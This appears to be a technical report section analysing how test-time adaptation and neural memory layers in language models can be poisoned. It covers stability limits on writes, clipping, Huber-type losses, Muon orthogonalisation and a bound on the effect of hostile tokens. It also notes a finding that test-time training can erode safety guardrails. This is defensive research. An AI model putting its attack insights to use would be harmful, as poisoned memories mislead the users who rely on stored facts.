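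The next defence trains the model to give the same answer for an image and for randomly altered copies of it, which tends to break carefully tuned pixel patterns. The last keeps a slow running average of the weights, to which each update contributes 0.1%. CoTTA, which uses both defences, initially held the attack's success rate on marked images to about 13%, but the rate rose to about 41% when the attacker also altered the malicious images at random.

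Cong and colleagues found that simple image processing, such as reducing the number of colours, JPEG compression, and random resizing, failed to stop their attack. Adversarial training did stop it, but it lowered the model's accuracy and made each round of training take about 13 times as long.

Clean images can undo much of the damage if enough arrive afterwards. When DUA processed 500 poisoned images and then 500 clean ones, it got 66.2% of blurred pictures right, compared with 58.1% for the unadapted classifier. When the clean images came first, it got 44.4%. Even at DUA's minimum weight, 500 clean images replace about 92% of the stored statistics, so the order should matter this much.

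Clean images that arrive before the attack help less. After 5,000 of them, the rotation-predicting classifier had gained 8.5 points on blurred pictures, but it then lost 22.6 points after 100 poisoned images. An operator could also reset randomly chosen weights to their original values. In one version, each update has a 1% chance of resetting each weight, so poisoned changes fade as they would under a forgetting rate of 0.01. This defence alone left error rates of 29.7% and 50.7% under the two attacks of Su and colleagues. Adding it to all the other defences brought no further benefit.

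### How memory layers differ

Memory layers also learn from unlabelled input, but they don't share normalisation statistics in this way. An adaptive classifier usually keeps one set of weights for everyone, whereas a memory layer keeps a separate memory for each sequence, and most designs reset it afterwards. One user's text therefore doesn't change another's memory, even if the hardware processes both at once. This makes the high success rates that Wu and colleagues reported a poor guide to the risk for Titans or Gated DeltaNet. Su and colleagues' experiments are more relevant, because the poison had to act through learned changes.

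The two kinds of model also learn most from different inputs. Entropy-based methods learn most from images that the model classifies fairly confidently. They learn little from images on which it is nearly certain, and many reject images on which it is very unsure. A delta-rule memory writes more as its error grows, if the step size stays the same. An attacker trying to exploit a classifier that filters out uncertain images therefore needs images that it gets wrong with fair confidence, while text that contradicts what the memory has stored can be enough to exploit the memory.

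A confidence filter would work badly in a surprise-driven memory, because a memory that skipped every badly predicted input would fail to store new facts. An image classifier can skip a foggy image that it classifies with low confidence, since thousands of others show the same fog. Clipping interferes less with learning because it limits large writes without rejecting them.

Rotation prediction is closer to a memory layer, because its updates come from a prediction error and tend to grow with it. Cong and colleagues found it the easiest method to poison. This suggests that error-driven updates can be exploited, but rotation prediction also changes far more of the network than TENT does, which might explain the result instead. Nobody has tested the two explanations separately. Cong and colleagues also found that harmless corrupted images had higher losses than clean ones, so a large error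 could not reliably distinguish poison from the unfamiliar images that adaptation is meant to handle.

Slow averaging works for classifiers because fog or blur affects many images in the same way, so the model can learn the correction gradually. An account number may appear only once in a memory's input, and small updates would hardly store it. The slower second matrix in *Integral DeltaNet* avoids part of this problem because the main memory can still learn quickly.

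Even updates that an operator makes on purpose can have side effects. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) found in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* that test-time updates can weaken a language model's safety training.

Recovery is also harder for a neural memory than for an image classifier. Any unpoisoned foggy image helps a poisoned classifier relearn how to handle fog, because all such images carry the same kind of information. If an attack overwrites an account number in a memory, later harmless text can't restore it unless that text happens to repeat the number.

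## Step sizes, normalisation and clipping as limits on one input

A memory that has to store new facts can't reject every input it predicts badly, but it can limit how much any one input changes it. Some limits keep a single write from overshooting, some cap the effect of an extreme value, and some fix the size of a whole chunk's update. All of them work better against one extreme input than against a long run of moderate ones.

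### When a write stops being a correction

After the delta rule writes θekᵀ, the error under the same key is

v − (M + θekᵀ)k = (1 − θ‖k‖²)e.

The product θ‖k‖² therefore determines whether a write corrects the memory or damages it.

| θ‖k‖² | Error after one write | After five identical writes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 3% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | −50% | −3% |
| 2 | −100% | −100% |
| 2.5 | −150% | −759% |

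When the product is at most 1, the error shrinks without changing sign. Between 1 and 2, the error changes sign with each write but still shrinks, and above 2 it grows. The write multiplies everything else stored along the direction of k by the same factor as the error, so a product above 2 also amplifies old facts that were not in the input.

The product grows with the square of the key's length, so a key three times as long makes it nine times as large. If the components of a 128-dimensional key have a typical size of 1, its squared length is about 128, and a step size of 0.5 gives a factor of about −63. Cui gives this as the reason HOLA lengthens keys only for reading its cache.

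Forgetting and momentum change these limits. Titans computes the error before it erases, so it multiplies old content along the key by 1 − α − θ‖k‖², which becomes negative once α and θ‖k‖² add up to more than 1. With momentum and no forgetting, repeating an input makes the memory diverge only if θ‖k‖² exceeds 2(1 + η), which is 3.8 for η = 0.9. However, the memory overshoots if θ‖k‖² exceeds (1 − √η)², which is about 0.0026 for the same η.

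### Keeping the step within the limit

The usual safeguard is to scale every key to length 1 and pass θ through a sigmoid, which keeps the factor 1 − θ between 0 and 1 whatever text the attacker chooses. In models that add up a chunk's gradients, repeated inputs can still make the update overshoot.

*Longhorn* (2024) calls unit keys restrictive and proposes an implicit update instead. It chooses the new memory M′ that minimises

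‖M′ − M‖² + β‖M′k − v‖²,

where β, also computed from the token, sets how much the new pair matters compared with staying close to the old memory. Setting the derivative to zero gives M′ = M + βe′kᵀ, where e′ is the error that remains after the write. Solving for e′ gives e/(1 + β‖k‖²), so the update is a delta-rule write with step size

θ = β/(1 + β‖k‖²).

The error now shrinks without changing sign, whatever the key's length. With β = 1 and a key of length 3, one write reduces the error to a tenth, while the plain delta rule with θ = 1 would multiply the error by −8. The size of the write can't exceed √β‖e‖/2, which it reaches when ‖k‖ = 1/√β. Since a sigmoid keeps β below 1, an attacker gains nothing from very long keys, but a very long value still produces a large write.

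*Longhorn* uses a faster approximation of this update in its models. It keeps only the diagonal of kkᵀ, so each write multiplies each entry in column i of the memory separately by 1 − θkᵢ². No entry can diverge, but the update no longer compares the memory's whole output with the new value. If the same pair keeps arriving, an entry in column i settles at v/kᵢ. For the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value 5, the entries become 8.33 and 6.25, and the memory returns 10, because the output is the value multiplied by the number of nonzero components in the key. Repetition could therefore exaggerate a claim even though the update is stable. This conclusion comes from the equation; the published tests used ordinary text and synthetic recall tasks.

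The uncertainty-weighted memory of Bui and colleagues has a step size of the same form, with β = p/r. Their approximation with one uncertainty value per key component has a related weakness because it does not record uncertainty about combinations of components. Similar keys can therefore keep triggering overly strong writes. To reduce this, they lower the recorded uncertainty more with each write, which weakens later writes.

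### A worst-case guarantee for the delta rule

The delta rule, applied to one row of M, is the least-mean-squares (LMS) filter, which engineers have used since 1960 to estimate unknown weights from noisy measurements. *H∞ optimality of the LMS algorithm* (Hassibi, Sayed and Kailath, 1996) proves a guarantee for this filter that assumes nothing about the noise, so it also covers noise that an attacker chooses.

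Let M\* be any fixed matrix, such as the memory we would like the model to have. Let nₜ = vₜ − M\*kₜ be the part of each value that M\* doesn't explain, which includes any false content. Let pₜ = (M\* − Mₜ₋₁)kₜ be the difference between what M\* and the actual memory return just before the write. For a constant step size with θ‖kₜ‖² below 1 at every token, the guarantee is

Σ‖pₜ‖² ≤ ‖M\* − M₀‖²/θ + Σ‖nₜ‖².

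In words, the total squared error can't exceed the total squared disturbance plus a term for the starting memory.

A short calculation proves the inequality. The error that drives the write is e = p + n, so each write changes the squared distance between M and M\* by

−2θeᵀp + θ²‖e‖²‖k‖².

Since θ‖k‖² is at most 1, this is no more than −2θeᵀp + θ‖e‖², which simplifies to θ‖n‖² − θ‖p‖². Summing these changes over all tokens gives the guarantee, because a squared distance can't be negative. If θ varies, the same steps give a version that weights each token's terms by its own θ, so false values count for more in tokens with large steps.

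Hassibi and colleagues also prove that no method using only past data can guarantee a smaller ratio of error to disturbance than LMS, provided the squared key lengths sum to infinity over an endless input. They compare LMS with recursive least squares, which always uses the weights that best fit all the data so far. In a small example with a step size within the limit, the worst-case ratio stayed at 1 for LMS but rose above 1 for recursive least squares and kept growing. With the step size above the limit, LMS did much worse than recursive least squares.

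The input that harmed recursive least squares most contradicted the true signal early on and then faded. The LMS error then went to zero, but the recursive least squares error did not. This result is relevant to memories that protect well-supported content, such as the one Bui and colleagues base on the Kalman filter. Recursive least squares is a special case of that filter, so an early run of false statements might be harder to correct in such a memory than in a plain DeltaNet. However, Bui and colleagues' model lets uncertainty grow again between writes, which should help it recover.

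The guarantee is too weak to protect individual facts. Suppose the memory already equals M\* and returns u, a value of length 1, for some key of length 1. One hostile token pairs this key with −u, so its disturbance has length 2 and the guarantee allows later squared errors of up to 4. With θ = 1, the memory returns −u the next time the key appears. The squared error is exactly 4, so the attacker has reversed the fact without violating the guarantee.

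Hassibi and colleagues prove a similar result for normalised LMS when errors are measured after each write. The normalised LMS step is the same as the exact implicit step in *Longhorn* and needs no upper limit on β. They point out that returning the latest observation does equally well by this measure, so a memory can meet the standard even if it accepts every input in full.

The proof assumes a linear memory and doesn't cover momentum, forgetting or outdated chunk gradients. *H∞ Optimality Criteria for LMS and Backpropagation* extends it to nonlinear models, but only when the starting weights are close to the true ones and the disturbances are small. An attacker trying to force large errors in a Titans network has no reason to keep the disturbances small.

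### Clipping and the Huber loss

Stability limits stop writes from overshooting, but larger errors still produce larger writes. Gradient clipping stops this growth for large errors by shrinking any gradient longer than a chosen limit to that limit, without changing its direction.

The Huber loss builds a similar cap into the memory's objective. For an error of length a, the loss is

½a² if a ≤ δ, and δ(a − ½δ) if a > δ.

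The slope of the Huber loss stops growing once the error ‖e‖ reaches δ, so a write with step size θ and key k has size θ‖k‖ × min(‖e‖, δ). For keys of length 1, this is the same as clipping the gradient at δ.

Behrouz and colleagues propose Huber losses as part of MIRAS, their framework for designing memories by choosing a structure, loss, forgetting rule and update method. Other losses in MIRAS respond very differently to outliers. The table gives the size of a write before it is multiplied by θ, when the key has length 1 and the error is in only one component.

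| Error | Squared error | Huber, δ = 0.5 | Loss for shifted values, Δ = 0.5 | Cubed error (MONETA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 12 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 7,500 |

The loss for shifted values trains the memory against the worst small change to each value, up to length Δ. Behrouz and colleagues describe it as a form of robustness, but it adds θΔ to every write that has any error, which would make hostile writes larger. MONETA, one of their three proposed models, uses the cubed error as its loss, so doubling the error quadruples the write.

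YAAD, the model Behrouz and colleagues designed to resist outliers, uses a variant that switches to a gradient using only the sign of each component of the error when the error passes δ. Suppose the error is (3, 0.1), with δ = 1 and θ = 1. Ordinary clipping changes the memory's answer by about (1, 0.03). Taken literally, the YAAD formula changes it by (1, 1), although the second component needed a change of only 0.1. For a value with 128 components, a write above the threshold can have size 11.3δ, so it may be larger than one just below the threshold. Behrouz and colleagues suggest smoothing the sign function to stabilise training, which would also reduce the effect on components near zero.

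The model also computes δ from the input, so an attacker could look for text that raises the cap, as with the step size. A fixed δ would prevent this.

Behrouz and colleagues report in Google's blog post that YAAD, MONETA and a third model, MEMORA, all improved on existing models in ordinary language tests. MONETA did so with a loss that magnifies outliers, so these scores are little evidence of whether YAAD's cap would help against an attack.

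### What clipping costs

A new fact resembles an outlier. With values of length 1, the memory's error on it has length 1, compared with 2 for the strongest contradiction of a stored fact. A cap of δ = 1 halves the contradicting write and does not change the write for the new fact, but any lower cap weakens both.

Suppose θ = 0.5 and δ = 0.25. Without clipping, the memory learns half of a new fact at its first mention. With clipping, it learns an eighth, so it needs four mentions to learn half. The contradicting write falls from 1 to 0.125, the same size as the write for a genuine fact. A familiar input with an error of 0.1 is below the cap, so its write doesn't change.

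Clipping is more clearly worthwhile against errors far outside the normal range, such as those that unusually long value vectors could cause in Titans. A cap slightly above the largest errors in ordinary text would limit the effect of these outliers and barely weaken the storage of genuine facts. To choose the cap well, one would need to measure the errors in a trained model, including on documents full of rare names and numbers.

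### Runs that diverged without an attacker

Saka found that overly large updates raised the loss of Nemotron-Diffusion-8B, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model. With a step size of 0.01 and no clipping, the loss rose from 9.3 to 41.6 on the first book, and the updated weights changed by 11% of their size. The loss fell on all ten books, by 8% on average, when the step size was 0.0003 and updates were clipped.

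The model's training objective helps explain the divergence. It masks a random fraction t of each chunk and multiplies the loss by 1/t, so a chunk with 1% of its words masked gets a weight of 100. Clipping is suitable here because those large gradients come from the random choice of t, not from anything important in the text.

But Saka changed the step size and the clipping together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clipping. The step size may well have mattered more. With the same clipping and a step size of 0.001, the loss overshot early in the text and improved on only eight of the ten books. Saka clipped each update to a "relative norm" of 0.5. If this means half the size of the weights, the limit might never have taken effect, even in the run that diverged, where the weights moved by only 11% in total.

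A step size that is safe for one model can be too large for another. The step size of 0.01 that broke the diffusion model gave the best results for Qwen3-1.7B without clipping, but it made Qwen3.5-4B worse on all 12 books in its test.

Swamynathan met a similar problem in SR-TTT, the small model with a store for surprising tokens. Layer normalisation gives its keys a squared length roughly equal to their number of components, d, so the step size has to stay near 1/d, or about 0.016 for 64 components. Training diverged in low-precision arithmetic until Swamynathan clamped the learned step size to this range and ran the memory updates in 32-bit precision. As with Saka's fix, two changes were made at once, so the clamp may not be the only reason training stopped diverging.

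Both failures happened on harmless text. They suggest that the stability limits matter in practice and that an attacker might be able to trigger divergence in a model whose step sizes are safe only on average, though neither experiment tested such an attack.

### Fixing the size of a chunk's update

LaCT and the language models of Cai and colleagues control the combined update from a chunk of tokens rather than each token's write. They orthogonalise this update with Muon, an optimiser from ordinary training. The update is a matrix, and any matrix is a sum of patterns that each link one input direction to one output direction with a certain strength. Orthogonalising keeps the patterns but brings their strengths close to 1.

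An attacker then can't enlarge the update with extreme values, and surprising and dull chunks produce updates of about the same size. In Cai and colleagues' smaller models, each memory matrix is 192 by 192, so an update that uses every direction has a size of about √192, or 13.9.

The attacker can still influence which patterns the update contains, and orthogonalising strengthens the weak ones. Suppose a chunk's ordinary text produces one pattern of strength 1, and a hostile sentence adds a separate pattern of strength 0.01. With the coefficients Cai and colleagues publish, their five-step procedure changes the ordinary pattern's strength to about 0.98 and raises the hostile one's to about 1.02. A hostile pattern of strength 0.001 would reach 0.47.

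A real chunk of 4,096 tokens probably already produces patterns in most directions, so a single sentence may not add a pattern in an unused direction. An attacker with the weights could search for directions in which ordinary text produces only weak patterns. Repeating one sentence throughout the chunk gains little, because the sentence's pattern can't grow much beyond strength 1.

These models also rescale each row of the memory after an update, so the memory can't grow without limit. Every new chunk therefore erases some of the old content, even without a forgetting gate. If a row has length 1 and the update adds a perpendicular row of length 1, rescaling leaves 71% of the old content.

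How much of the original content survives repeated updates depends on which copy the model rescales. In Cai and colleagues' models with routed memories, each new update starts from the rescaled memory, so ten such updates leave 3% of the original content. LaCT adds updates to a copy it never rescales and rescales only the version it reads from, so ten equal, perpendicular updates leave 30%. These percentages assume updates as long as the original rows, and real ones may be shorter. In LaCT, each later chunk also has less influence than the one before, so a hostile chunk would do more lasting harm near the start. In the routed models, the latest chunk always has the most weight.

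MEMORA limits the memory's size by keeping every entry positive and making the entries add up to a fixed total, so strengthening one entry weakens others. A flood of inputs can't make the entries grow without limit, but it can still displace what was stored.

### How small writes add up

Clipping each write also limits what all writes can do together. Suppose the model shrinks every write to length c at most before adding it to the momentum. The momentum then has length at most

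c + ηc + η²c + … = c/(1 − η).

At each token, the memory keeps a fraction 1 − α of its contents and adds the momentum. With constant α and η, all the writes together therefore contribute at most

c/(α(1 − η)).

For c = 0.01, α = 0.01 and η = 0.9, the limit is 10. A single write never contributes more than 0.078, but if every token makes a write of length 0.01 in the same direction, the total reaches 5 after 79 tokens and 9 after about 240. Storing one value of length 1 under a key of length 1 takes a matrix of size 1, so a few paragraphs of small writes could in principle outweigh several stored facts.

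The attacker doesn't need writes large enough to be clipped. Writes of length 0.005, half the cap, eventually add up to 5 if they all point in the same direction.

Error correction makes the full limit hard to reach, because the writes shrink if the attacker repeats one pair. If each write is perpendicular to all the others, the total levels off at about 0.68 instead of 10. An attack would come closest to the limit with varied keys that share a direction and errors that keep pointing the same way.

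A tighter cap doesn't solve the problem, because it shrinks the contribution of genuine facts by the same proportion. The cap c would have to be 0.0005 to ensure that no amount of hostile text changes any answer by more than 0.5. A fact mentioned once would then contribute at most 0.004, too little to be of much use.

The limit also depends on gates that an attacker may influence. If hostile text lowers α to 0.001 and raises η to 0.99, the limit for c = 0.01 rises from 10 to 1,000. If α can reach zero, there is no overall limit. A designer who wants a firm limit has to restrict the gates as well as the writes.

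### A certificate for a few hostile tokens

A more useful bound would apply to an attacker who controls only a limited number of tokens. Clipping provides one for a linear memory that uses keys of length 1, keeps θ at or below 1, caps errors at δ, and updates after every token without momentum. The bound limits the difference between the memory's state after reading a text with m hostile tokens and its state after reading the same text without them.

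Each hostile token can move the two states apart by at most θδ. On the tokens that both versions share, the writes can't increase the distance between the states. Along the key, a write brings the two states closer or, if both errors exceed the cap in the same direction, shifts them equally. It leaves their difference in perpendicular directions alone. The final difference is therefore at most

mθδ,

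and no answer to a query of length 1 can change by more than this. With θ = 0.05 and δ = 0.5, ten hostile tokens can change an answer by at most 0.25. But one mention of a genuine fact stores at most 0.025, so the certificate protects only facts that the text has supported many times.

This argument doesn't extend to a full language model, because it assumes that the hostile tokens leave the keys, values and gates of all other tokens unchanged. That is nearly true in the first layer, apart from the few tokens that a short convolution mixes together. In deeper layers, earlier memories or attention spread the passage's influence to later tokens, so the number of affected writes may be much larger than m. In a network memory such as the one in Titans, the same write can also push two different states further apart, because the loss is no longer a bowl-shaped function of the weights. Momentum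 and chunked gradients would need separate proofs.

Even in the simple memory, clipping doesn't stop a small write under the victim's key. A cap of 0.25 cuts an error of length 2 under a random key to an eighth of its size, but it doesn't change an error of length 0.2 under the victim's exact key, which can do just as much harm.

The certificate also assumes that the hostile tokens don't make the memory forget. If one of them triggers the forgetting gate, neither clipping nor a smaller θ protects what the memory has stored. Preventing this requires a separate cap on forgetting, such as the one in E²-TTT, but the cap also stops the model from quickly clearing its memory when a new document begins.
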